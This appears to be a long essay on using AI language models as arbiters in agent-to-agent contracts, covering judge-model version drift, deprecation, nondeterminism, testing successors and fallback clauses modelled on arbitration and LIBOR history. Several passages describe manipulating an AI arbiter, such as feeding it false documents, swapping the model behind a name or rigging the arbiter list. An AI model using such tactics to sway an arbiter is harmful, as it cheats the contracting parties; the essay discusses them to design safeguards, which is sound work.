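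Even when Guo told the models to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A and B therefore shouldn't expect two versions of the arbiter model to apply an instruction such as "split incidents only in clear cases" equally strictly.

The two versions agreed more on which papers were stronger. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. When Guo let each version accept the top 30% of papers by its own ranking, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the original ratings. Most of the change was in the cutoff for acceptance, though the versions also ranked some papers differently.

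Guo also tested whether the newer models raised different points or just rated more harshly. Guo removed the ratings from each version's written critiques, then had both versions rate both sets. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, so much of the change came from the critiques themselves. Zhang and Yang found something similar in their open models. When a score moved by at least one point, the two explanations made essentially the same points in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. A and B should keep the arbiter's reasons, because comparing them may show why a new version rules differently.

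Guo's study can't yet show which version is the better reviewer. Guo registered tests against the conference's actual decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Those tests will help people who want to predict what a conference accepts, but the version that predicts better isn't necessarily more faithful to what A and B meant.

Two other audits support the general pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each of the five version changes shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points. The average rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6.

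*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares the accuracy of successive releases of the MiniMax model and reports no reliable gain in any of nine comparisons. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. An update can therefore change an arbiter's rulings without making them more accurate.

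### From grading to reading contract terms

These experiments measured grading, which differs from interpreting a contract. A reviewer has to decide what standard to apply, because the prompt usually doesn't specify one. An arbiter has a narrower question, and the invoices and reference cases indicate where the parties set the threshold. Guo's 52-point drop therefore doesn't imply that half of all rulings on "distinct" would change. The 11 changes in 99 Kleros disputes are probably a better guide, though they come from one pair of versions and one company's customers.

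*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) is also closer to the arbiter's task, because it tested models that apply a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 70.5% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, all in the intended direction. This suggests written terms can strongly influence a model's decisions. But moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond normal variation. A and B therefore need to keep the layout of the agreement and the prompt constant, as well as the model version.

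The warning about averages should also apply to contract terms, since an arbiter too weighs several features of a case and then sets a cutoff. The warning about explanations should apply as well, because a version of the arbiter can describe the break-ins accurately and still set the cutoff in the wrong place.

### Pinning the version

A and B can avoid all this by pinning the model, as with Hall's locked judge for prediction markets, as long as someone keeps running it. If the developer publishes the weights, A and B can each save a copy and put its hash in the agreement. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to keep running the same version.

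Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement schedule for Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Opus 4.5, announcing its retirement on 23 November 2026 and retiring it on 22 January 2027. Opus 4.6 will remain available until at least 5 February 2027. The September 2025 version of Sonnet 4.5 stopped working after 14 months. At that rate, a three-year agreement could easily outlast two arbiter models.

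OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice. But on the same schedule, GPT-4.1 gets only three months' notice, from 14 October to 14 January. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

A company that resells access to a model can withdraw it before the developer retires it. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.6 on 1 September, five months before the earliest date Anthropic might retire it. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's platform partway through the study.

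Providers can also remove settings. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November. The agreement should therefore include the full text of the prompt and specify what happens if a setting no longer exists.

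Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring back an old arbiter, but the promise doesn't give A and B a right to use it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company still offers Opus 3 on request after retiring it in January 2026, but doesn't promise to do the same for other models. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights if a model proves dangerous enough, because someone could steal them. That seems right, even if A and B still need the model to settle a $1,400 dispute.

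Even the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds away each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together, and that the size of the group can change how it carries out the calculation. The language model then gives slightly different scores to the possible next words, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring word. If "one" and "three" are nearly tied, that difference can decide the ruling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a provider can put a new version behind an unchanged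 name, so the agreement should name a dated version where one exists.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects to Hall's proposal on the grounds that the losing side could run the locked model again and get the opposite answer. It reports that a company called EigenAI got identical results in all 10,000 test runs by using the same type of processor and its own math software. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* proposes that the parties commit to a procedure that anyone can replay and check. Gensyn sells tools for this, but it concedes that such a procedure makes the outcome binding without guaranteeing that it is correct.

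Identical results would help A prove that B had reported a false ruling. They would also hide how close the decision was, because a model that barely preferred "three" would answer "three" every time. A cheaper option is to run the model 11 times and accept the majority answer. If 70% of single runs answer "three", one run has a 30% chance of giving the other answer, but the majority of 11 runs has about an 8% chance. A clause could refer six-to-five splits to a person.

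Pinning also preserves any flaws that people discover later. If someone learns in the fourth month that a certain kind of false document sways the arbiter, either side can keep submitting such documents until the agreement ends. An update might fix the problem. When Zhang and Yang attached lists of other proposals' defects to sound proposals, the old Qwen version's scores fell by 0.95 points on average, but the new version's fell by only 0.30.

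A pinned model doesn't learn about later events. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but describes its knowledge as reliable only up to May 2025. The gap hardly matters for a term like "distinct" if the clause fixes the term's meaning at signing. For "known malware", the parties can keep the model pinned and put the current malware list in the record.

### Letting the version change

A clause could instead appoint whichever version of the developer's model is current when a dispute arises. A and B would then get any fixes and wouldn't have to worry about a particular version being retired. But the rulings could change without either side's consent.

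Suppose B had raised its price to $11.63 per incident because the arbiter counted 860 in a trial before signing. If the updated arbiter counts only 800, B earns $9,304 instead of about $10,000. B accepted the risk of a low count when it set the price, but it couldn't price in the effect of a version that didn't exist yet.

The parties could also choose when to file. If B learns that a new version favours sellers, it can delay a dispute until the update, while A has a reason to file before it. The clause can prevent this by assigning each report to the version in force when B delivered it, as long as that version still runs.

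### Testing a new version before it takes over

A and B could keep a pinned version of the arbiter model and replace it only with a version that passes a test they agreed on at signing. Zhang and Yang propose such a test, which takes about 200 model calls.

The twelve reference cases in A and B's clause are too few for this. Following Zhang and Yang's design, they could store 48 cases, with 12 that are clearly one incident, 12 that are clearly several, and 24 drawn at random from B's ordinary reports. They would agree on the answers to the clear cases. For the other 24, they would store the scores that the original arbiter gave at signing, without claiming that those scores are correct. A rule for new versions could then work like this:

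1. Run the new version four times on each case with the original prompt. At two cents a ruling, these 192 calls cost less than $4.
2. Refuse the new version if more than half of its scores are identical, or if it fails to separate the clear cases.
3. Refuse it if it puts the cases in a substantially different order.
4. If the order is similar but more than 10% of the rulings have changed, recalibrate by moving the cutoff.
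5. Otherwise, accept it.

Applying this rule to the table of invented scores would mean recalibrating Update 1 and refusing Updates 2 and 3. The rule is stricter than Zhang and Yang's advice, which allows users to rescore everything with the new version when the order changes. Rescoring makes sense for someone ranking proposals, but for A and B it would mean accepting a new meaning of "distinct".

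The third step needs a precise limit. Zhang and Yang's table flags a change of order whenever two versions agree less with each other than each agrees with itself on a second run. All three open models and the GPT pair would fail by that standard, even though the researchers treat the GPT change as fixable by recalibration. A and B could instead allow a margin of 0.1 on the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the 48 test proposals, Qwen and GPT would then pass and Gemma and Mistral would fail, which fits the researchers' diagnoses. But four pairs are too few to show that 0.1 is the right margin.

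Recalibration also leaves many disagreements. Adjusting GPT's scores using the 48 test proposals cut the share of accept-or-reject decisions that differed between versions from 32.7% to 19.1% on the wider pool. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting one strict model with 100 human-graded essays reduced its wrong pass-or-fail decisions from 57% to 26%. The clause should therefore require the recalibrated version to pass the same test on cases the parties didn't use to choose the cutoff.

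A small test's biggest weakness is that its cases may not resemble the real ones. Moving from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 changed 12.5% of decisions on the 48 test proposals but 32.7% on the wider pool. By contrast, Gemma's average shift was much larger on the test set than on the pool. Even if the 48 cases were typical, a version that changes 15% of rulings would have about a 13% chance of staying under the 10% limit by luck. Sunkavalli calculated that comparing 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, but that detecting the smallest would take about 100.

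A limit on the number of changed rulings also doesn't account for which party benefits. If four of the 48 rulings changed, all in A's favour, the new version would pass. If the 48 cases were typical, the rulings on about 83 of every 1,000 reports would change, a difference of $830 in A's favour.

A and B can cover much of this by running both versions on 1,000 of B's past reports and comparing the bills. At two cents a ruling, running both versions once costs $40 in total, so there is little reason to stop at 200 calls when $10,000 is at stake. The clause could bar any version that changes the total by more than 2%, or the total for any common type of incident by more than 5%. To stop B from picking convenient reports, the parties should draw them at random before signing and store their hash.

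A and B should compare each new version with the original, because small changes add up. In Guo's small sample, two of the four steps from Opus 4.6 to 5.5 each moved the accept share by less than ten points, but the share fell by 70 points overall. If A and B compared each version only with the one before it, they could miss that five updates, each changing 8% of rulings, had together changed up to 40%.

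The reference cases should also stay private. If a trade association published them with their answers, a later model might see them in training and pass the test from memory. Guo gave Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on, and it named a first author for 27, correctly each time. The association could publish a hash of the cases and show the text only to the parties and the arbiter.

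The test can also reject an improvement. Gemma 4 changed the order of the proposals, but it agreed with human reviewers about which proposals were sound more than the other five open versions did. Its correlation with the reviewers was 0.59, while the others' ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. If A and B's original arbiter misread some of the 24 ordinary cases, a better version would look worse for reading them correctly. The clause should therefore let the parties accept a rejected version if both sign. If either won't sign, the rejection helps only while the old version is still running, which may be another 60 days.

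## Replacing an arbiter that is gone or no longer trusted

If the developer retires A and B's arbiter model and no newer version passes their test, someone else has to decide what "distinct" means. A fallback clause names that replacement. Many agreements between people had no such clause, or had one that didn't work, and A and B can learn from three of these failures.

### The National Arbitration Forum

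The National Arbitration Forum was the largest administrator of consumer arbitration in the United States. Sito wrote in the University of Chicago Law Review that millions of standard contracts required customers to take their disputes to it. On 14 July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum, alleging that it claimed to be neutral despite extensive ties to the debt-collection industry. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) reports that the Forum denied this but agreed to stop administering consumer cases from 24 July. The Forum still existed, because it kept its work on internet domain names, but it would no longer hear the disputes that customers were required to bring to it.

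Under Section 5 of the US Federal Arbitration Act, judges must by default appoint a substitute if there is "a lapse" in naming an arbitrator. But many courts make an exception if the named forum was "integral" to the bargain, meaning that the parties would not have agreed to arbitrate before anyone else. Contracts rarely specify whether the forum was integral, and appeals courts have disagreed on the question.

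Raheel Khan bought a Dell computer in 2004 and sued Dell in July 2009, alleging that a design defect made it overheat. Dell's terms required disputes to be resolved "exclusively and finally" by arbitration that the National Arbitration Forum administered, and named no replacement. In *Khan v. Dell Inc* (Roth, 2012), the majority found it unclear whether "exclusively" described arbitration or the Forum. It resolved the doubt in favour of arbitration and required a substitute for the Forum.

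Joyce Green took out a loan in May 2012, almost three years after the Forum had stopped taking consumer cases, under a contract that still called for arbitration "by and under the Code of Procedure of the National Arbitration Forum". Easterbrook (2013), in *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance Illinois*, read this as a choice of the Forum's rules, which another arbitrator could apply. He also rejected the "integral" test, partly because trying to learn what had mattered to the parties would require a long and inconclusive trial. The dissenting judge objected that the court was rescuing a lender that knew, or should have known, that its arbitrator was unavailable.

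The Fifth Circuit, in *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), and the Second Circuit, in *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), read almost the same words the opposite way and refused to appoint a substitute. The contracts in these cases also included an instruction to file claims at one of the Forum's offices, which made the Forum look more like the only permitted arbitrator. Judge Pooler wrote in *Moss* that the reason for the Forum's absence didn't matter if the parties had chosen it exclusively.

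This uncertainty hurt the parties mostly by delaying their cases. Deborah Moss's judge first sent her to arbitration, the Forum turned her away, and she had to return to court. In Khan's case, it took two and a half years to decide who should hear the dispute, and by then no one had considered whether the computer was defective.

A better-planned closure still led to a lawsuit. In 2021 the government of Dubai abolished an arbitration centre and gave its work to a new one. The decree kept existing agreements valid, let sitting arbitrators finish their cases, and transferred the old centre's list of arbitrators. But a US trial court refused to send a $1.355 million dispute to arbitration because the old centre no longer existed. An appeals court reversed that decision almost two years after the case began (Clement, 2025, *Baker Hughes Saudi Arabia Company Limited v. Dynamic Industries*). The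 contract named the old centre's rules, but the appeals court found that the parties mainly wanted to arbitrate, wherever that might be. A sentence saying so in the contract could have avoided the argument over whether to arbitrate.

### The end of LIBOR

LIBOR was an interest rate meant to track what large banks paid to borrow from one another. A company might owe "three-month LIBOR plus 2%" on a loan, so both sides relied on an outside source for a number, much as a smart contract relies on an oracle. Investigators found that banks had rigged the rate, and the lending it measured also shrank. The *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of 2021*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, put the contracts that used LIBOR at more than $200 trillion worldwide and noted that many had no workable replacement rate.

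For swaps and similar contracts, the trade association ISDA (2020) published a protocol that changed existing agreements. A firm signed it once instead of renegotiating with every trading partner, but it changed a contract only if both sides had signed, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *LIBOR Transition*. More than 13,500 firms had signed by March 2021, according to Mayer Brown's *What the FCA’s announced Index Cessation Event means for the 13,500+ adherents* (2021).

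Mondaq's *Implementation Date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol Approaches* describes one trigger for replacing LIBOR in swaps, a public statement by the regulator that the rate no longer represented its market or would stop doing so on a given date. Neither party to a swap could declare LIBOR's end itself. The UK regulator made its announcement on 5 March 2021, and ISDA (2021) confirmed the same day that it counted as a trigger for all 35 versions of LIBOR. Most would end after 31 December 2021 and five dollar versions after 30 June 2023, so the parties had months or years to prepare.

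The dollar replacement, SOFR, is based on overnight loans backed by US government debt. These are safer than loans between banks, so SOFR was usually lower than LIBOR, and a simple swap of one for the other would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The protocol therefore added a fixed spread:

replacement rate = SOFR-based rate + median past gap between LIBOR and that rate

Paul, Weiss' *LIBOR Cessation* notes that the median gap was calculated over the five years before the announcement. For three-month dollar LIBOR it was 0.26161 percentage points, or $26,161 a year on a $10 million loan. A fixed number could not match the gap on every future day. If the gap would have been 0.10 points, the borrower overpaid by about $16,000 a year. But both sides knew the formula before they knew which side it would favour.

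Congress dealt with many of the remaining contracts in March 2022, in a statute now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* (2022). The Federal Reserve's choice of replacement rate applied automatically if a contract named neither a specific replacement nor a person to choose one, or if the person it named didn't choose in time. The statute also cancelled fallbacks that relied on LIBOR itself or told someone to ask banks for quotes. Parties could opt out in writing, and a contract that already named a usable rate, such as a bank's prime rate, kept it.

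In exchange for this certainty, the parties lost the right to object. Under the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022), the switch was not a breach and gave nobody a right to cancel, and those who made it were protected from lawsuits.

A and B could use a similar adjustment. If B charges $11.63 per incident and the successor counts 800 incidents per 1,000 reports instead of 860, raising the price to $12.50 for later reports would keep B's income at about $10,000 per 1,000 reports. This adjusts only the total, so it would not correct changes in how the successor treats particular types of incident.

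### The WTO's empty appeals bench

The World Trade Organization's rules let a country that loses a trade dispute appeal to a standing Appellate Body. The body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. All WTO members have to agree on appointments, so any one of them can block a new judge. The United States did so for years, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, treated their own past rulings as binding and missed deadlines. When two judges' terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one judge remained, so the body could no longer hear appeals. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

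The vacancy helps the losing country, because a first-round ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. The country can stall the case by appealing to an appeals body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

In April 2020 the European Union and a group of other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute, using a separate WTO rule that lets countries agree to arbitrate. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, normally within 90 days, and participants promise not to take disputes with one another to the WTO's vacant Appellate Body. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately. They included China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. Like ISDA's protocol,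 the arrangement works only between those who have joined, so the United States can still appeal a first-round loss to the vacant body and leave the winner with nothing.

### What A and B should settle in advance

The agents' clause for replacing an arbiter should first define failure by events that an outsider can check. The National Arbitration Forum stopped taking consumer cases in July 2009 but kept operating, so "unavailable" would be too vague. Clear events would include a provider's withdrawal notice, three days without an answer, or a hash that doesn't match. "Loss of confidence" would not work as a test, because the losing party could always claim it.

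Whoever declares that an arbiter has failed should have no stake in the result, like the regulator that announced the end of LIBOR. A trade association or the escrow company could do it, as long as its fee doesn't depend on which arbiter serves. The successor should come from a list that both sides accepted at signing. If both sides have to agree to each new appointment, either one can keep the post empty whenever that suits it.

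A and B also need to decide which earlier rulings a successor must follow. If it can ignore them all, it could reverse the ruling that stolen-password break-ins count separately, which B may have relied on to price its reports. But if it must follow them all, it would also have to follow any made by a corrupt arbiter. A and B can require it to follow earlier rulings on the same type of report, except those made after the old arbiter was last known to be sound.

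Finally, no one should profit from a vacancy. The $1,400 should stay in escrow, and the clause could give the interest to the eventual winner. At 5% a year, a 60-day gap costs about $12, which is worth paying to remove the incentive to cause a vacancy.

### Gaps in the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

Stone's protocol protects the rules of a pending case better than the choice of arbiter. The mandate in force when the deal began still applies, but it fixes the web address of the list of arbiters, not the names on it. SwarmSync publishes the list, so it could change the names after A has filed. A new arbiter would still be valid because it needs authority only when it signs the ruling.

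The random draw doesn't remove this problem, because it picks a position on the list. Suppose the draw produces the number 1,234, and the software divides it by the length of the list and uses the remainder. With 50 arbiters, the case goes to number 34. If SwarmSync adds one name, it goes to number 10. Anyone who knew the number and controlled the list could make small changes to the list until the case went to a friendly arbiter. The draft requires the dispute file to include any copy of the registry needed to verify a ruling, or a hash of it, but nothing requires that copy to date from before the filing.

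Including a hash of the arbiter list in the mandate would fix the list's contents, but many of the listed arbiters might retire during a three-year agreement. The mandate should therefore also include rules for adding arbiters, and additions should apply only to later deals.

The mandate has no required field for who would supply a fallback panel if SwarmSync closed the whole pool. Like the Forum's customers, A and B would then have a signed agreement but no available arbiter.

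Another rule stops the case if either principal's proof of its legal capacity expires during a dispute, and by default the buyer gets a refund. A buyer who expects to lose could therefore get its money back by letting its own proof expire. Holding the money would be safer, as it also is when an arbiter is late.

Under the draft, rulings signed before a registry revoked the arbiter's credential also stand whether the arbiter retired or turned out to be corrupt. The text mentions proof of a credential's status, but the sample code checks the credential's start and end dates and not whether the registry revoked it in between. A developer who copied the code could accept a ruling from an arbiter that had already lost its authority.

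### A fallback clause for the incident deal

A and B could add this to their agreement (again an illustration, not a tested form):

> The arbiter has failed if its provider has withdrawn the version in Annex B, if the arbiter has not answered for three days, or if a weekly check shows that a different model or prompt is producing its answers. Disagreement with a ruling is not a failure. Only the monitor named in Annex C may declare a failure, and it must respond to a party's request within five days. The first model on the reserve list in Annex D that still runs and passes the test in Annex E replaces the arbiter, and neither party may refuse it. If none passes, or the monitor does not respond in time, the American Arbitration Association appoints a person as arbiter. The parties prefer any of these arbiters to a court. The successor decides open disputes on the same question, record and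 standard, and follows earlier rulings on the same type of report. If a weekly check fails, rulings given since the last clean check do not count. Disputed money stays in escrow until the first clean check after a ruling, and the winner receives the interest. All deadlines pause until a successor starts. Either party may end this agreement for future reports on 30 days' notice, but this clause still covers reports already delivered.

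The sentence about preferring any of these arbiters to a court answers the question that divided the judges in the Forum cases. Annex E would contain the stored cases and limits that A and B use to test a new version of the arbiter. A and B would also need the association to agree to act as the last resort.

Suppose a provider announces on 1 March that it will withdraw the arbiter model on 30 April. The monitor can confirm this from the public notice, and the first suitable reserve takes over on 30 April. The reserves may have been withdrawn too. If each of three reserves has a 40% chance of being gone after two years, and the chances are independent, there is about a 6% chance that none is left. But developers often withdraw several of their models together, so the list should include models from several developers and at least one model whose weights both sides have saved.

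The two months' notice also lets each side time its filing to get the arbiter it prefers, as with an update. The parties could require that disputes over reports delivered before the notice be filed with the old arbiter by mid-April, which would leave it time to rule.

**A compromised model.** Suppose the check on 1 May is clean, the arbiter awards B the $1,400 on 5 May, and the check on 8 May finds a different model behind the same name. The ruling doesn't count, and the successor arbiter decides the dispute afresh. Nobody has to prove that the substitute model affected the ruling, and because the money is still in escrow, nobody has to recover it from B. If the ruling was honest, B loses a few days and will probably win again.

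The clause doesn't cover a genuine model that someone has learned to fool with false documents, because the model will still pass every weekly check. A and B could add another test, in which the monitor inserts such documents into the 48 stored cases and declares a failure if more than five rulings change.

Suppose A has lost nine of its last ten disputes and wants a new arbiter. If each side had an even chance in every case, A would do this badly or worse only about 1% of the time, so its suspicion is understandable. But B may have conceded the disputes A was likely to win, so the arbiter may have seen mostly A's weak cases. The clause is therefore right not to treat the record alone as a failure. A can ask B to sign a replacement, or give notice and stop buying reports.

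That exit matters because a party with no legitimate way out may look for another one. The United States had complaints about the Appellate Body's record and no power to dismiss it, but it could block appointments. A might likewise try to overload the arbiter with requests until the arbiter had been silent for three days. Under this clause, A would receive no money for doing so and couldn't choose the successor, but it would still gain if the first reserve favoured buyers. If Annex E limits the difference in total counts to 2%, and the stored reports are typical, that gain would be at most about $200 on a $10,000 bill.

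## Does an arbiter remove the drift of meaning or only move it?

Stone argues that proof of what an agent did doesn't end disputes but "relocates them to spec interpretation". A critic can object to arbiters on similar grounds. When A and B disagree because A's concepts changed, they ask an arbiter, J, to settle it, but J's concepts can also change. If the disagreement only moves from A and B to J, they have paid J's fee without resolving it.

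### The objection

J has its own ontology. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) examines an answer in which ChatGPT used the categories of living organisms, inanimate objects, characteristics, abilities and social behaviour, and seemed to assume that nothing could be both living and inanimate. The model wasn't following a stored list of categories, and any formal ontologies in its training data were only documents among millions of others. J will also sort incidents into categories, which A and B can learn only from its answers.

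The meaning of J's instructions can drift as well. Under the clause, J must interpret "distinct" as both parties "understood it" at signing, and apply each answer to reports of the "same type". One version of J might judge what the parties understood by how they billed, and the next by what they would have said if asked.

A also has to predict J's rulings to know what the reports will cost, and it does so using the same changed concepts that caused the dispute. With its new model, A sees three break-ins through one password as plainly one incident, so it will expect J to agree.

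If A and B appointed another arbiter, K, to decide what "same type" means in J's instructions, someone would then have to interpret K's ontology and instructions, and so on without end.

### When a goal outlives the model it was written in

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a similar problem within a single agent. A programmer writes the agent's goal in terms of the agent's model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell whether it has reached its goal.

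De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model back into states of the old one. If U gives each old state a value, and φ turns each new state into probabilities over the old states, the agent can value a new state by averaging U over those probabilities. A program searches for φ and a translation in the other direction that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

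In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search was, in rounded form:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
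| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.50, 3 with probability 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal keeps its meaning, because only the new right end corresponds to the old one. But a contract might pay the agent whenever it is in the left half of the corridor, which meant cells 1 and 2 in the old model. In the new model, cells 1 and 2 still qualify and cells 4 and 5 still don't, but the translation gives the middle cell a 50% chance of qualifying. The contract's author never had to decide whether a middle cell counts, because the old model didn't have one.

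An arbiter that inherits a term from an older ontology may face the same difficulty. The clear cases carry over, and disputes arise over the rest. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and requires an impractical amount of computation for large ones, so A and B could not use it to translate "distinct" from one language model to another.

### A ruling can be final and still be wrong

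In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. He was answering sceptics who hold that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. If they appoint an official scorer, the scorer's count is final, even if it includes a run that nobody made.

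But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. Because the rule has a core of settled meaning, a final ruling can be wrong. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game no ruling could be wrong, and the players could only guess what the scorer would do.

*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper that builds on Hart, points out that a judge giving a decision both declares an outcome, which takes effect for the parties, and asserts that the rules support it, which may be false. If J rules that the password break-ins are three incidents, the ruling settles the dispute and B gets the $20, but A can still argue that J misread the agreement.

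That is enough to stop the regress. American courts have dealt with a regress of this kind over who has the authority to decide. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), the parties had two contracts, one with a clause delegating questions about arbitration to an arbitrator and another with a clause choosing a different forum. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's unanimous opinion distinguished four levels of dispute:

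1. Who is right on the merits?
2. Did the parties agree to arbitrate the merits?
3. Who decides whether they agreed to that?
4. If two contracts conflict about who decides, which contract applies?

The Supreme Court held that a court must answer the last question. That ends the regress because a court's authority doesn't depend on either contract. A and B can end their own regress by agreeing that J's ruling, or the decision on a single appeal from it, is final.

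Even without such a rule, the regress might be short. If each dispute has a 10% chance of causing another about the arbiter's instructions, 140 disputes lead to 14 more, then 1.4, and so on, for a total of 140/(1 − 0.1), or about 156. The total grows without limit only if each dispute causes at least one more on average.

Finality doesn't prevent drift, though. If J's concepts shift, its wrong rulings will be just as final as its right ones. Hart accepts that a game can survive occasional wrong rulings, but if they become frequent and the players still accept them, it has become a game of scorer's discretion.

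Hart doesn't say how many wrong rulings that takes. A and B could set a limit using the 24 clear cases they stored for testing new versions of the arbiter. An arbiter that gets one wrong is merely fallible. If it gets eight wrong and the parties keep accepting its rulings, "distinct" has come to mean whatever J says. A token vote starts closer to scorer's discretion, because the voters earn money by matching one another.

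### One arbiter for twenty agents

A shared arbiter may be worthwhile even if it only moves the drift. Twenty agents that all trade with one another form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). Without an arbiter, each pair would have to work out where their concepts differ and how to handle the differences. With one, each agent only has to learn how its own reading differs from the arbiter's, which takes 20 comparisons in total. An agent that gets a new model then has to repeat one comparison instead of 19.

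Finding the differences takes little work with or without an arbiter, because each agent can answer the same test cases once and a program can then compare all 190 pairs. The arbiter mainly saves the agents the work of negotiating over those differences.

The saving also depends on how many partners each agent has. If each of the 20 agents trades with only two others, there are only 20 pairs to compare, so an arbiter saves nothing. A and B alone would need one comparison without an arbiter but two with J, so their only reason to use J would be its neutrality, unless B's other buyers use J too.

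Sharing an arbiter also concentrates the risk. If J changes, all 20 comparisons go out of date on the same day, and one bad concept can affect all 190 relationships. But monitoring one arbiter is easier than monitoring 190 private understandings, and the 20 principals can share the work.

### What reference cases fix

The reference cases specify J's answers but not how J reaches them. If J rules that one stolen password opening three servers makes three incidents, it doesn't matter to B whether J counted servers, repairs or alerts. Two versions of J with different ontologies can give the same answer. If a new version gives a different answer, both parties can see the change at once, whereas they noticed the change in A's concept only when the totals differed.

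The difficulty begins with cases that aren't on the list. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether to use his left hand, do it slowly or put the hat under the seat. He relies on common sense and on what he knows about what adults consider important. J has to make a similar judgment about whether a new report is of the "same type" as a stored one, and it can only use its own concepts.

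If incidents differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the attacker used a stolen password or whether everything happened on one day, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and twelve reference cases settle at most 12 of them. An arbiter could decide the remaining 1,012 or more in any way without contradicting a stored answer. Most of those ways would seem bizarre to any reader, but only because readers already share many concepts.

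Hart thought a rule against vehicles in a park plainly applied to cars. His critic Lon Fuller doubted that even plain cases were settled, and asked about a truck that serves as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller's point was that nobody can determine whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

A and B's reference cases have the same weakness. If an attacker uses one password to open 500 servers in a minute, the case matches the stored example except in size, and B can bill $5,000. That bill is absurd if A was paying to learn about attackers, but reasonable if A was paying B to inspect every damaged server. The parties should therefore store a reason with each answer, such as "three, because each server needed its own inspection". The meaning of the reason can drift too, but an arbiter that has both can notice when the reason no longer supports the answer.

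### Concepts that two agents have to share

J's ontology would matter less if A, B and J all had to share the relevant concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can count on this. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, called a latent, but the agents may use different latents.

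A container of gas gives an example. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and Alice's latent Λ is the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the other. The second, redundancy, means that she could work out the temperature from either chunk alone. Temperature meets both conditions approximately.

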